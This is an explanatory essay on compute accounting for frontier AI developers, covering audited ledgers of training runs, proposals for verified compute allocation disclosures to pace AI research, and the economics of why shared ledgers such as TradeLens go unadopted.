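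Some work done on AI chips is not AI work. If a developer says that some of its chip hours went to scientific simulations, the auditor may be able to inspect the code, provided it is not sensitive, or ask the company to move the work to other chips. The auditor can also consider whether the claim is plausible. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that implausibly claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

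Employees may know about a run that the instruments missed. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, not including many of the people who build and maintain the data centres. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are already used in other fields and need no new hardware. How well they work depends on how loyal employees are and how many of them have to know about the hidden run, a number that automation could reduce. The EU's existing whistleblower protections apply to breaches of the AI Act, and the JRC's experts suggest that regulators consider whether AI developers' staff need more protection.

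A released model's performance can also point to unreported compute. The JRC study suggests estimating a model's initial training compute from its benchmark scores. If a model performs far better than expected from the compute in its ledger entry, the regulator has a reason to investigate. However, better algorithms and distillation produce the same effect, so the scores don't prove that an entry is false or missing. The method also doesn't help with unreleased models.

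### Several clouds and several countries

Frontier developers rarely depend on one provider. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main providers in 2026. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. No single provider knows the size of such a developer's fleet, so the auditor has to combine records from all of them. A missing provider can distort the total more than all measurement errors combined. If 100,000 of Developer A's 500,000 chips were with a provider that refused to cooperate, those chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

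The auditor also has to ensure that when one company rents chips from another, at least one of them reports those chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes an agreement under which Anthropic would rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. If each company assumed the other would report these chips, the ledger would omit enough capacity for more than 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP every 90 days. A sensible rule would assign every chip to one company for each hour and require both the owner and the tenant to sign the record of any transfer.

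Even the companies define their own compute differently. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic pays for the compute that other firms' clouds use to offer its models, whereas OpenAI, at least before 2026, did not pay for the equivalent compute at Microsoft. An auditor's choice to include or exclude this compute could change a developer's total by 10% to 25%. For capacity accounting, who controls the chips matters more than who pays for them, because only someone who controls them could use them for a hidden run.

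The JRC study reports that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need foreign governments to cooperate or would have to enforce its law abroad. It suggests that developers instead voluntarily ask their cloud providers for records as proof of compliance. A shared ledger could accept such records from any country. Developers with something to hide would be the least likely to provide them, but readers who noticed a conspicuous gap in the account would at least know where to look.

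### When only some developers take part

A ledger that covers only the largest developers would leave out most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, when roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation. Around 32,000 H100s, or 0.2% of that total, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. The ledger therefore could not establish that no one else had trained a model with that much compute.

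The ledger could still support claims about its members. If Developer A accounts for nearly all of its capacity, a customer or rival has good evidence that it did not train a second frontier model, whatever companies outside the ledger are doing. This could be enough for an agreement among the leading developers, if the others are too far behind to take advantage of it. The ledger would also let researchers compare how members use their compute.

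These claims depend on the ledger covering the whole company. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind uses slightly less than half of Google's AI compute, and the rest goes to cloud customers and internal systems such as recommendations. A ledger that covered only DeepMind could balance while leaving out the millions of chips elsewhere in the company. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, so accounting for their entire fleets would also make the ledger far more complete. Cloud companies that train no frontier models could join as owners, listing their chips and the tenants who control them.

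## Verified compute allocation disclosures

Verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD) are the most concrete current proposal for putting capacity accounting into practice. They are regular, audited reports of how a company divides its compute. Lifland made the case for VCAD on 10 November 2026, and Dean and Larsen published a plan for implementing it a week later. All three publish through the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. They want to enable pacing, which means taking deliberate steps to delay when AI reaches a given level of capability. A company that promised to slow down could use the disclosures to show that it was keeping its promise.

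### From logs to published shares

The company starts by logging everything its chips do. Each entry in its database describes a workload, such as a training experiment or a customer's requests to a model, and lists the chip-hours, chip type and time window. The other details depend on the kind of workload.

| Workload | Who is responsible | Other details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | The employee who owns the job | Code and datasets, any jobs or AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
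| Serving customers | The customer's account or access key | Model, amount of text, and whether the results feed into training |
| The company's own use of its models | An internal access key | The same details as for customers, and any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | The owner of the monitoring system | Model, amount of text, and which workloads it monitors |

The log also includes transcripts of what the models read and wrote, except where the company has promised not to retain a user's data. Links between entries allow some checks. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, one customer's requests involve 41 million tokens and a monitoring job covers the same number. If the job had covered far fewer, an auditor could ask why.

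Some of this infrastructure probably exists already. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* describes a system Anthropic built to distribute its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It would be hard to run such a system without knowing which jobs went where.

Next, the company converts its chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and adds them up. The conversion rate can change the result considerably. Suppose a company does all its research on 100,000 new chips and serves customers with 200,000 H100s. If each new chip counts as two H100s, research takes 50% of the company's compute. If each counts as three, research takes 60%.

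The company then uses AI and human reviewers to separate work that makes its models more capable from everything else. It also estimates idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet in use. Dean and Larsen give two examples of the result, both with invented percentages.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
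| Serving customers, with results later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Total devoted to capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |

Serving customers counts towards capabilities when the company later trains on the results, which is why the first total is 66% and not 64%.

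With pacing, the company would use most of the freed compute to serve more customers, so it could still earn revenue from it. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI) by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to prepare more durable rules.

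The company would publish its compute shares regularly, for example every two weeks. Each report would also explain the method, list the chip conversion ratios, estimate the error and describe any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities work, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to appear.

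Dean and Larsen want companies to report through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial filings or direct regulation as soon as possible. The SB 53 framework may be a weak channel. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and another that it actually follows.

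Financial filings carry more serious penalties. Anthropic now has to make them because it listed its shares on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its prospectus already gave the cost of its compute, so a breakdown by chip-hours would be a natural addition. But US companies file quarterly, so the two-weekly figures would have to be published elsewhere.

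Even with penalties, executives could lie, or their staff could deceive them. Dean and Larsen still expect that a legal duty to report would make the figures more accurate, because a chief executive who might be liable for a false report would want thorough internal checks.

### The auditor and the 6% error

Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen list seven ways to cheat, most of which involve tampering with the logs. But a company could also have someone else do the work on outside compute, or label capabilities research as something else. These last two particularly worry Dean and Larsen because a company could drift into either without anyone intending to deceive, so they propose that each report explicitly state that the company is doing neither.

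Dean and Larsen argue that the basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They believe additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This figure is a forecast, not a measurement from any company. They also say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

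Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the purpose. If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% for capabilities could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. The slowdown would be weaker but still substantial compared with the 66% in the first example. The same error would be much more damaging in a ledger of training runs. Developer A's unexplained remainder in the earlier balance was also 6%, and it was enough for a hidden run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

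### Workloads instead of models

A training ledger entry describes one model, while a VCAD report covers a company's work over a period, and most readers would see only the totals. Developer A's 90-day run would appear only as part of the share for capabilities R&D, so a regulator could not tell from the report whether any model had crossed a legal threshold.

Percentages also don't show growth in total compute. A company that devotes 20% of its compute to capabilities uses the equivalent of 100,000 chips if it has 500,000, and 200,000 if it has a million. Readers would need the total as well, or at least the auditor's assurance that it had not risen sharply.

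The private logs, though, could fill some of the biggest gaps in a training ledger. They would record the synthetic data and reinforcement learning attempts that replay misses, and which customer or internal use fed into training. An auditor could add this compute to that of the main run to calculate a model's total under the European Commission's rules. However, Dean and Larsen's list of fields does not include a model identifier for R&D jobs. Unless one were added, the auditor would have to work out which model each job helped to produce from the code, the datasets and the links between jobs.

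Each company would also keep its own database, and could change old entries before the auditor arrived. To make such changes detectable, companies could collect each day's log into a Merkle tree and post the root to a shared ledger, where outside witnesses would countersign it. The auditor could then check random entries against the posted root, and if a company had reclassified a job, the auditor would still see the original label.

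If five companies each posted a root every day and a report every two weeks, they would add about 2,000 entries a year, which is easily manageable. They would also have to agree on chip conversion ratios, on who reports rented chips, and on common categories, which would be by far the hardest part.

### Research with two purposes

Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as any compute that improves capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. This includes compute used for training more capable models, running experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and using models internally to help with any of these. They admit that a crisp definition is difficult, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't use its non-capabilities compute to make its models much more capable.

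Some familiar safety work fits this definition badly. A developer might remove instructions for making pathogens from its training data, purely to prevent misuse. Dean and Larsen list data filtering as a central example of capabilities work, so on a literal reading the removal would count towards the cap. Another team might train a model to notice its own mistakes so that it misleads people less often. If the method works, the model will probably also get better at programming, but nobody knows this when the job starts and has to be labelled.

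Under a strict rule and a 15% cap, a safety project with useful side effects would compete for compute with projects that exist only to improve the product, and would probably lose. A looser rule would give companies an obvious way to hide capabilities work. In the second example, non-capabilities R&D takes 11% of compute. If an auditor decided that half of it also improved capabilities, the capabilities total would rise from 20% to 25.5%. Disagreement over one category could therefore change the total by nearly as much as the whole 6% error.

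The random sample of projects offers some protection against mislabelling. If 10% of the compute in the non-capabilities category were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be 45% for a single report and 84% over three reports. But readers would have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description alone.

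An earlier plan from the same group was meant to avoid the distinction. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggested that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. It predicted that most research would mix safety and capabilities and that regulators would struggle to separate them, so it proposed that companies publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors.

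Publication is a better solution for mixed research, because the auditor only has to check that the company published the work. But companies would be reluctant to use their latest code in experiments they had to publish, which could make the research less relevant to frontier models. Some capability gains would also remain. The plan's model assumed that the 25% for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly, doubling the effective allocation to capabilities. The AI Futures Project therefore proposed starting with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it.

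### The argument that pacing needs these records

Lifland argues that nearly every pacing scheme needs VCAD, apart from extreme measures such as shutting off the chips. In Lifland's account, a scheme can slow AI research by restricting an input, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research, or by requiring safeguards that make the inputs less productive. Safeguards also depend on restrictions, because a company that fails to meet them has to stop some of its work.

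A company could evade any of these rules by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. The auditor must therefore establish that the monitored compute was used as the company claims and that no other compute exists. Lifland concludes that both an inventory of chips and a record of their use are necessary, and gives the argument a confidence level of "medium".

The waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested on 30 November is a good test of these disclosures. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The restriction isn't defined by shares of compute, but to enforce it, an auditor would have to know that none of the developer's internal jobs used the new model for research and that no outside company was using it for research on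 the developer's behalf.

Lifland also argues that delaying training runs is not enough. If researchers keep finding better algorithms during a delay, the improvements accumulate and may cause a sudden jump when training resumes. Competitors could also steal them in the meantime. A small example is Anthropic's postponement of the main training of its next model from November to January. According to UA.News, smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for some of the delay. A record of training runs would show the delay but not this research, which a record of all workloads would include.

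The strongest part of the argument is the need to account for all of a company's chips, since hidden compute makes any rule easy to evade. The case for sorting all the work into categories is weaker. An auditor enforcing a ban on large training runs, for instance, only has to establish that no chips took part in one. Publication is even less important, and Lifland accepts that it is desirable but not essential.

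Compute is also only one input to AI progress. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to security, safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees are due to follow. This could slow progress considerably without changing the chip-hours for any category.

Lifland and Dean, who proposed VCAD, are open to other forms of pacing. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger would rather stop companies from using new models internally than shift their compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo) reply that they think a cap on R&D compute is about as good or slightly better. They would prefer to combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and limits on internal use have more long-term benefits. They would support either one alone if it were much more feasible politically.

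The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, took a more conditional position in August 2026. It was responding to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the capacity to pace automated AI research. IFP found good evidence that companies were automating more of this research, but much less evidence about how much this would speed up progress or what risks it would create.

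IFP therefore proposes setting thresholds for the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks. The government would encourage a company to move resources towards customers, new applications and safety research only if the company crossed a threshold. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they "aren't certain" that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

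Until then, IFP wants policies that target only serious and irreversible harms, don't hold back the spread of existing AI, and are worth having even if the risks prove small. It also wants them to avoid penalising cautious companies or creating a regulator that someone could misuse. Disclosure alone meets most of these conditions, since it doesn't restrict any research. The condition about cautious companies is harder to meet, because a company that voluntarily disclosed its allocation would reveal its priorities to rivals that didn't disclose theirs.

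The two groups disagree mainly about when to restrict research. A 15% cap from January 2027 makes sense only to someone who already considers the danger serious enough to justify it. Both groups would move compute towards customers and safety, though, and IFP's plan would need records much like VCAD's once a company crossed a threshold. Preparing the logs and auditing beforehand is therefore reasonable under either view, and IFP separately recommends public support for verification technology.

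A common objection to any such cap is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. It predicts that restrictions on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

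### Reactions by December 2026

No frontier developer appears to have publicly accepted or rejected VCAD by early December. Shortly before the proposal came out, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compared what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were asking for and found a variety of proposals without clear rules. OpenAI's leaders have since backed Jakub Pachocki's common limits instead, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Measuring how well a model predicts text reveals more about the model itself than counting chip-hours does, but a developer could still keep an untested model on uncounted compute.

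Much of the criticism concerns pacing in general. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what the term means operationally and that many of the proposed mechanisms are flawed. VCAD at least answers the first complaint by specifying log fields, categories and a reporting schedule.

David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's legislative plan as "regulatory capture". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but businesses with many small custom models cannot. The cost of a logging system is also largely fixed, so the objection would apply to VCAD if the rules covered small developers. It is a much weaker objection to a scheme that covers only the five or so largest.

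Access for auditors may be a bigger obstacle. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but thezvi reports that they are not providing all of it, because they have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and inconvenient. A VCAD auditor would ask to see the code, datasets and timing of every experiment the company runs.

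## Why a worthwhile ledger can go unadopted

Developers might refuse to install a ledger of training compute even if engineers had solved the technical problems and its benefits exceeded its costs. They would pay for the logging, storage and auditors, while much of the benefit would go to customers, governments and the public. This kind of adoption failure can happen because the people who benefit avoid paying, or because the companies that pay cannot recover the money through their prices.

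### Public goods, club goods and free-riding

A public good is something that many people can use without using it up, and that its provider cannot stop anyone from using. The open part of Developer A's sample entry, which includes checkpoint fingerprints and a rough FLOP range, is a public good because a thousand people can read it as easily as ten, and anyone can pass on a copy.

A club good can also serve many users at once, but the provider can exclude some of them. The exact chip-hours in the same entry would be a club good if only the regulator, the auditor and paying insurers could see them. A ledger can therefore be either kind of good, or a mixture, depending on who has access.

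An externality is an effect of a decision on people who have no part in it and who neither pay nor are paid for the effect. If Developer A's entry helps a regulator spot an implausible figure from Developer B, the regulator benefits but Developer A earns nothing. A company weighing only its own costs and revenue would ignore this benefit, so it would join too rarely. Externalities can also be harmful. For example, if a developer is caught falsifying its entry, customers might doubt everyone else's.

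Free-riding means enjoying a benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose a ledger costs $50 million a year and is worth $100,000 a year to each of 1,000 business customers. If they split the bill equally, each would pay $50,000 and come out $50,000 ahead. But each share is only 0.1% of the budget, so withholding one probably wouldn't stop the ledger from going ahead. A customer that kept its $50,000 could therefore expect to receive the full $100,000 benefit anyway. If enough customers reason this way, the ledger won't be funded.

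Developers can also free-ride. If four of the five largest joined and governments became less worried about the industry, the fifth would benefit without disclosing its own training compute, and could read the other four's public entries.

Restricting the ledger to those who pay would reduce free-riding, but it would also exclude readers who might notice a false entry. Excluding them would save little, because serving an extra reader costs almost nothing.

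Customers already pay for the product, though, so a company could try to add the cost of the ledger to the product's price instead of collecting money from every reader. *Economics of Permissioned Blockchain Adoption* (Iyengar, Saleh and colleagues, 2023) explains why this can fail.

### A market with hidden quality

Their model is about supply chains. Manufacturers sell goods to consumers, who cannot see the quality before they buy. A high-quality product is worth H to the consumer, and a low-quality one is worth L. Consumers receive an imperfect signal of quality, which is correct with probability α. A permissioned blockchain holds information about how the goods were made and raises the accuracy of the signal to α + δ. Each manufacturer that adopts it pays a cost.

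Manufacturers first decide whether to adopt, then compete on price, and consumers use the signals to choose among the products. Manufacturers have already spent the money on adoption by the time they set prices, so one that raised its price to recover the cost would lose its customers to a cheaper rival.

Consumers gain because they buy fewer low-quality products, and the blockchain is worth having if their gain exceeds the total cost of adoption. But competition keeps prices close to the cost of making the goods, so manufacturers earn no more than before and are worse off by the cost of adoption. No manufacturer therefore adopts in equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own decision.

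A well-run database that gave consumers the same information at the same cost would have the same problem, because this reasoning doesn't depend on using a blockchain.

### Two firms and a missing surplus

Suppose, using invented figures, that there are two firms, and each is equally likely to make a high-quality or a low-quality product. The signal about each firm is correct 60% of the time without a ledger and 80% with one, so α = 0.6 and δ = 0.2. A high-quality product is worth 100 more per consumer than a low-quality one. The ledger needs both firms to join, and joining costs each of them 3 per consumer.

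Half the time, the two firms have the same quality and the signals cannot help. In the other half, one firm is better, and the consumer has to work out which. Without the ledger, the signals are right about both firms 36% of the time. They are right about one and wrong about the other 48% of the time, so that the firms look alike and the consumer has to guess. The consumer therefore finds the better firm with a probability of 36% + 24% = 60%. With the ledger, the same calculation gives 64% + 16% = 80%. The average gain is:

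> 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10

Together the firms would pay 6, so the ledger would create a surplus of 4. The starting accuracy doesn't affect this result, because the formula uses only the improvement of 0.2. But if joining cost each firm 6, the total cost of 12 would exceed the benefit of 10, and the firms would be right to refuse.

If joining costs each firm 3, society is better off when both join. But if prices stay at the cost of production, each firm earns nothing before joining and loses 3 afterwards, whether or not the other firm joins. The ledger also doesn't work with only one firm. Each firm therefore does better by staying out, and the surplus of 4 is lost.

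Both firms would be worse off if they joined the ledger, even under a binding agreement, unless they also agreed to raise prices or someone else covered the cost. Better communication between them would not help, as it could in adoption problems where everyone would gain by moving together but nobody wants to go first. The 2023 paper proposes a system of payments to cover the cost.

The illustration differs from the model in having only two firms. Two firms might not compete hard enough to hold prices at cost, so the illustration has to assume that they do. It also matters that the ledger is shared, because if only one firm could prove its quality, it could charge extra until its competitors could prove theirs.

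Savings in production do not solve the problem either. *Permissioned Blockchain Adoption in Supply Chains*, a doctoral thesis by Wang, one of the model's four creators, adds a blockchain that can trace shipments. Manufacturers can then recall faulty goods earlier, which lowers the average cost of each product. Since every manufacturer on the blockchain has the same savings, competition passes them on to consumers. If the ledger saved each of the two firms 2 per product, the price would fall by 2 and consumers would gain 12 instead of 10, but the firms would still lose 3 each.

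### When buyers suspect a firm that stays out

An earlier version of the model, a 2020 working paper with the same title, instead takes prices as fixed, so manufacturers can profit on each sale and compete for customers through the quality that consumers expect. Wang's thesis includes a fixed-price version and uses the term "adoption failure" for a blockchain that would improve overall welfare but that nobody adopts. In this version, consumers always gain from adoption, while manufacturers may gain or lose.

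A better signal moves sales from low-quality manufacturers to high-quality ones, so a manufacturer with poor products has a reason besides the cost of the technology to keep consumers uninformed. In the competitive version, by contrast, even a manufacturer with excellent products gains nothing from proving their quality.

When prices are fixed, adoption also depends on what consumers infer about a firm that stays out. Suppose each firm in the illustration earns 20 on a sale and must decide whether to join the ledger before it knows how good its product will be. On average, each firm makes half the sales whether both join or neither does, so it earns an average of 10 if neither joins and 7, after paying for the ledger, if both do.

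If consumers draw no conclusion from a firm's absence, either firm can stay out and keep earning 10, so neither joins. But consumers might assume that a firm outside the ledger has something to hide. If only one firm joined, the other would then lose all its sales, so it would rather join and earn 7. Consumers' suspicion can therefore keep both firms in a ledger that makes each of them worse off, and consumers receive their gain of 10.

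A manufacturer's decision also depends on the number and quality of its competitors. Ramírez Sánchez (2022), in *Permissioned Blockchain in a Supply Chain Problem*, replaced the continuous mass of consumers in the 2020 model with a limited number and ran simulations. High-quality manufacturers benefited most from adoption because more consumers wanted their products. This advantage shrank quickly as more high-quality manufacturers entered the market, and with many manufacturers, adoption was no longer worthwhile. The thesis confirms that consumers benefit from adoption, but in its simulations their gain also faded when there were many manufacturers.

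The 2020 version is useful to advocates of a ledger because it implies that some firms will join without payment if buyers start to treat absence as a bad sign. In the 2023 version, a firm makes no profit on its sales, so losing customers would not be enough to make it pay for the ledger.

### A manufacturer that can raise its price

The result in the 2023 paper depends heavily on competition. If the two firms instead had no other rivals, could set their own prices, and knew that all consumers saw the same signals, whichever firm looked better could charge a premium equal to the difference in expected quality.

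Without the ledger, a firm that looks good has a 60% chance of being good, and one that looks bad has a 40% chance. The difference is worth 20 to consumers. With the ledger, the chances are 80% and 20%, and the difference is worth 60. Each firm can charge this difference as a premium when it looks good and its rival looks bad, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average profit rises from 5 to 15, which more than covers the cost of 3.

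| Effect of the ledger in the illustration | Prices held at cost | Prices fixed at 20 above cost | Two firms free to set prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| Each firm, after paying 3 | −3 | −3 | +7 |
| Everyone together | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Do both firms join? | No | Only if buyers distrust a firm that stays out | Yes, if each expects the other to join |

The total surplus is 4 in every column. In the last column, consumers are worse off even though they buy better products, because the ledger makes the firms look more different from each other, which weakens price competition. A ledger that firms adopt willingly is therefore not always good for consumers.

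*Blockchain Adoption in a Supply Chain with Manufacturer Market Power* (Iyengar, Saleh and colleagues, 2024) studies a manufacturer with no competitors. As in the last column of the table, better information makes the product more valuable to consumers, and the manufacturer raises its price to capture the gain.

The manufacturer in this sequel also dislikes risk, which gives it a second reason to adopt. Suppose it can buy parts from one supplier or split its order equally between two, and each supplier has a 10% chance of sending a faulty batch. If the manufacturer cannot tell whose parts went into which product, one faulty batch forces it to recall everything. Using two suppliers then raises the chance of a full recall from 10% to 19%.

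With a blockchain, the manufacturer can trace the parts and recall only the affected products. If it uses two suppliers, it has an 18% chance of recalling half its products and a 1% chance of recalling all of them. The average loss is the same as with one supplier and no blockchain, but a full recall is a tenth as likely. The 2024 paper finds that a manufacturer with a blockchain spreads its purchases among suppliers for this reason, and that the lower risk makes adoption more attractive.

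In Wang's version, the manufacturer always benefits if adoption is free, and it adopts if the cost is small enough. Wang takes this as evidence that the failure to adopt occurs only in certain kinds of market.

Most markets are somewhere between perfect competition and a single seller. *Timing of Blockchain Adoption in a Supply Chain with Competing Manufacturers* models two manufacturers that sell through one retailer. It finds that they should adopt blockchain only under certain conditions, which depend on how much consumers care about traceability. So competition alone does not rule out adoption. To predict whether a company will join a ledger, we need to know whether its customers value what the ledger proves and whether the company can charge them for that proof.

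### TradeLens

IBM and the shipping company Maersk built TradeLens, a shared ledger for container shipping, on a permissioned blockchain. They announced it in 2018 and closed it after four years. It is only a partial test of the model because it recorded how goods moved through ports and customs rather than product quality. But it involved real companies and real costs, and it needed competitors to cooperate.

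TradeLens addressed a real problem. *Managing a blockchain-based platform ecosystem for industry-wide adoption* (Jovanovic, Kostić and colleagues, 2022) explains that a single shipment can involve more than 40 organisations exchanging documents by email, fax and incompatible software. Processing the paperwork can cost more than moving the goods. The platform was meant to give everyone involved the same up-to-date record, while limiting who could see sensitive data.

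TradeLens, Maersk and IBM's shared shipping ledger, went live in December 2018, but companies were slow to join. Its head, Marvin Erdly, said it needed the other shipping lines: "Without that network, we don't have a product." Cargo owners use many lines, so a record of Maersk's ships alone would have been of limited use to them.

Several competitors did join. *The closure of TradeLens*, in the Port of Barcelona's innovation publication PierNext, reports that two of the largest, MSC and CMA CGM, joined in 2019 after changes to the platform's incentives and governance. By the middle of that year, five of the six largest shipping lines were using TradeLens, according to the technology analysis firm ABI Research. But connecting a company's systems could take much longer than signing up. IBM did not announce until June 2021 that Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express had completed their integration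 (IBM, 2021).

In November 2022, Maersk (2022) announced that it was closing TradeLens and planned to take it offline by the end of March 2023. Rotem Hershko, Maersk's head of business platforms, said that the company had built a viable platform but had not achieved the global industry collaboration it needed, so TradeLens was not commercially viable enough to continue as an independent business.

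### Who paid for TradeLens and who gained

Maersk and IBM paid to develop the platform, and the other shipping lines had to connect their systems and supply data about their shipments. But many of the benefits went to others, such as cargo owners, who could follow their goods, and ports and customs offices, which could handle documents faster. Jovanovic and colleagues observe that the value of such platforms is often unevenly distributed and hard to define and measure.

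This division of costs and benefits resembles the one in the 2023 model, and those who had paid did not get the money back. PierNext reports that cargo owners were not convinced they should pay extra for the service, and that TradeLens failed to win over freight forwarders, which arrange transport for cargo owners. Najati's 2025 study, *Exploring the failure factors of blockchain adopting projects*, drew on 12 interviews and likewise found that the platform had not persuaded users to pay. One expert interviewed blamed the lack of any way to share revenue among the participants.

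The model explains less well why the money was not recovered, because it assumes that competition drives prices down to cost, and container shipping was very profitable when TradeLens closed. Hookham, a representative of cargo owners quoted by the trade news site The Loadstar, called Maersk the world's most profitable shipping line and complained that the industry's exemptions from competition rules were too generous. Companies in that position could have afforded a platform that raised the value of their service. Several large lines did join, which is closer to what the 2024 model predicts for sellers with market power than to the complete refusal in the 2023 model.

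Ownership was a more obvious obstacle, because shipping lines that joined TradeLens would be giving data to a platform partly controlled by one of their largest competitors. Jens Roemer, who chaired the sea transport working group at FIATA, the international freight forwarders' association, told The Loadstar that Maersk was aggressively expanding into the rest of the supply chain and that people might assume it had used TradeLens to help. He considered neutrality essential for such a tool and thought TradeLens had none. Hookham worried that supposedly competing shipping lines might share their customers' data with one another.

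These suspicions could deter companies even if nobody misused the data. TradeLens called itself open and neutral, and its technology restricted who could read each record. But as Jovanovic and colleagues note, a blockchain's technical features are often not enough to make companies trust a platform. A company may accept that nobody can alter the record and still object to who sets the fees, writes the rules and decides what to build next.

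### Other explanations for the closure

TradeLens also had a network problem, because such a platform becomes more useful as more companies join. Jovanovic and colleagues explain that users tend to choose the platform they expect to attract the most members, so a better technology can fail to replace an established one even when everyone understands its advantages. Companies facing a network problem could all gain if they joined together, but each waits for the others, whereas manufacturers in the 2023 model lose money even if all of them adopt.

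Network effects probably explain the platform's slow start better than they explain its closure. According to ABI Research's count, most of the largest shipping lines had joined by 2019, yet the platform could not support itself three years later. It may have needed almost all of them, and many more ports and freight forwarders, before customers would pay.

Some of Najati's interviewees blamed the platform for being too complex and too ambitious. Others said its proprietary standards made it hard to connect to companies' existing systems. One complained that the governance was too rigid to adapt to changes in the market, while another blamed a lack of leadership and central authority. Both complaints could be true of different decisions, but they would need opposite remedies.

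Najati interprets the failure using Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. People can ruin a pasture by overusing it, whereas the main danger to a blockchain is that its members contribute too little. This is a useful way to think about TradeLens, but the evidence for it is limited. After the platform had closed, Najati contacted about 40 people through LinkedIn and interviewed the 12 who were available. Several were consultants or academics, and people can easily find reasons for a failure once they know about it.

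Jovanovic and colleagues conducted their 24 interviews between 2018 and 2021. They set out to explain how TradeLens was managing adoption and described it as a leading platform in its industry, so their account may be too favourable. Even so, they had identified slow adoption, uneven benefits and the need for a neutral sponsor before TradeLens closed.

Shared ownership might have made the competitors less suspicious, but it would not have guaranteed success. The International Chamber of Commerce reported that we.trade, a digital trade venture owned by 12 European banks, had also failed. The Loadstar noted that two platforms competing with TradeLens, the Global Shipping Business Network and DP World's Cargoes Logistics, were still operating, so the closure of TradeLens did not show that shipping had no use for such systems.

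TradeLens may also have cost more than it was worth. Cargo owners who declined to pay may have been free-riding or may have distrusted Maersk, but they may instead have found that the service saved them little. If so, closing the platform was the right decision, not an adoption failure. Its commercial losses don't show whether it was worth its cost, because TradeLens earned nothing from some of its benefits, such as less fraud or faster customs work. Finding out would require adding up the savings of every cargo owner, port and customs office and comparing the total with the platform's full cost.

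## Whether that argument fits frontier AI developers

The supply-chain model predicts that competing firms will refuse a shared record even when it would be worth its cost. For a ledger of training compute, that prediction needs four premises:

1. Most of the benefit falls on downstream users.
2. Developers bear the cost.
3. Developers cannot recover the cost through their prices.
4. Developers gain nothing else from the ledger.

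If all four assumptions are true, no developer will join without a payment or a mandate. The last assumption is too strong, because developers have good reason to want to know what their rivals are doing. The other three are closer to the truth, though partly for reasons the model leaves out.

### What a customer learns from a compute figure

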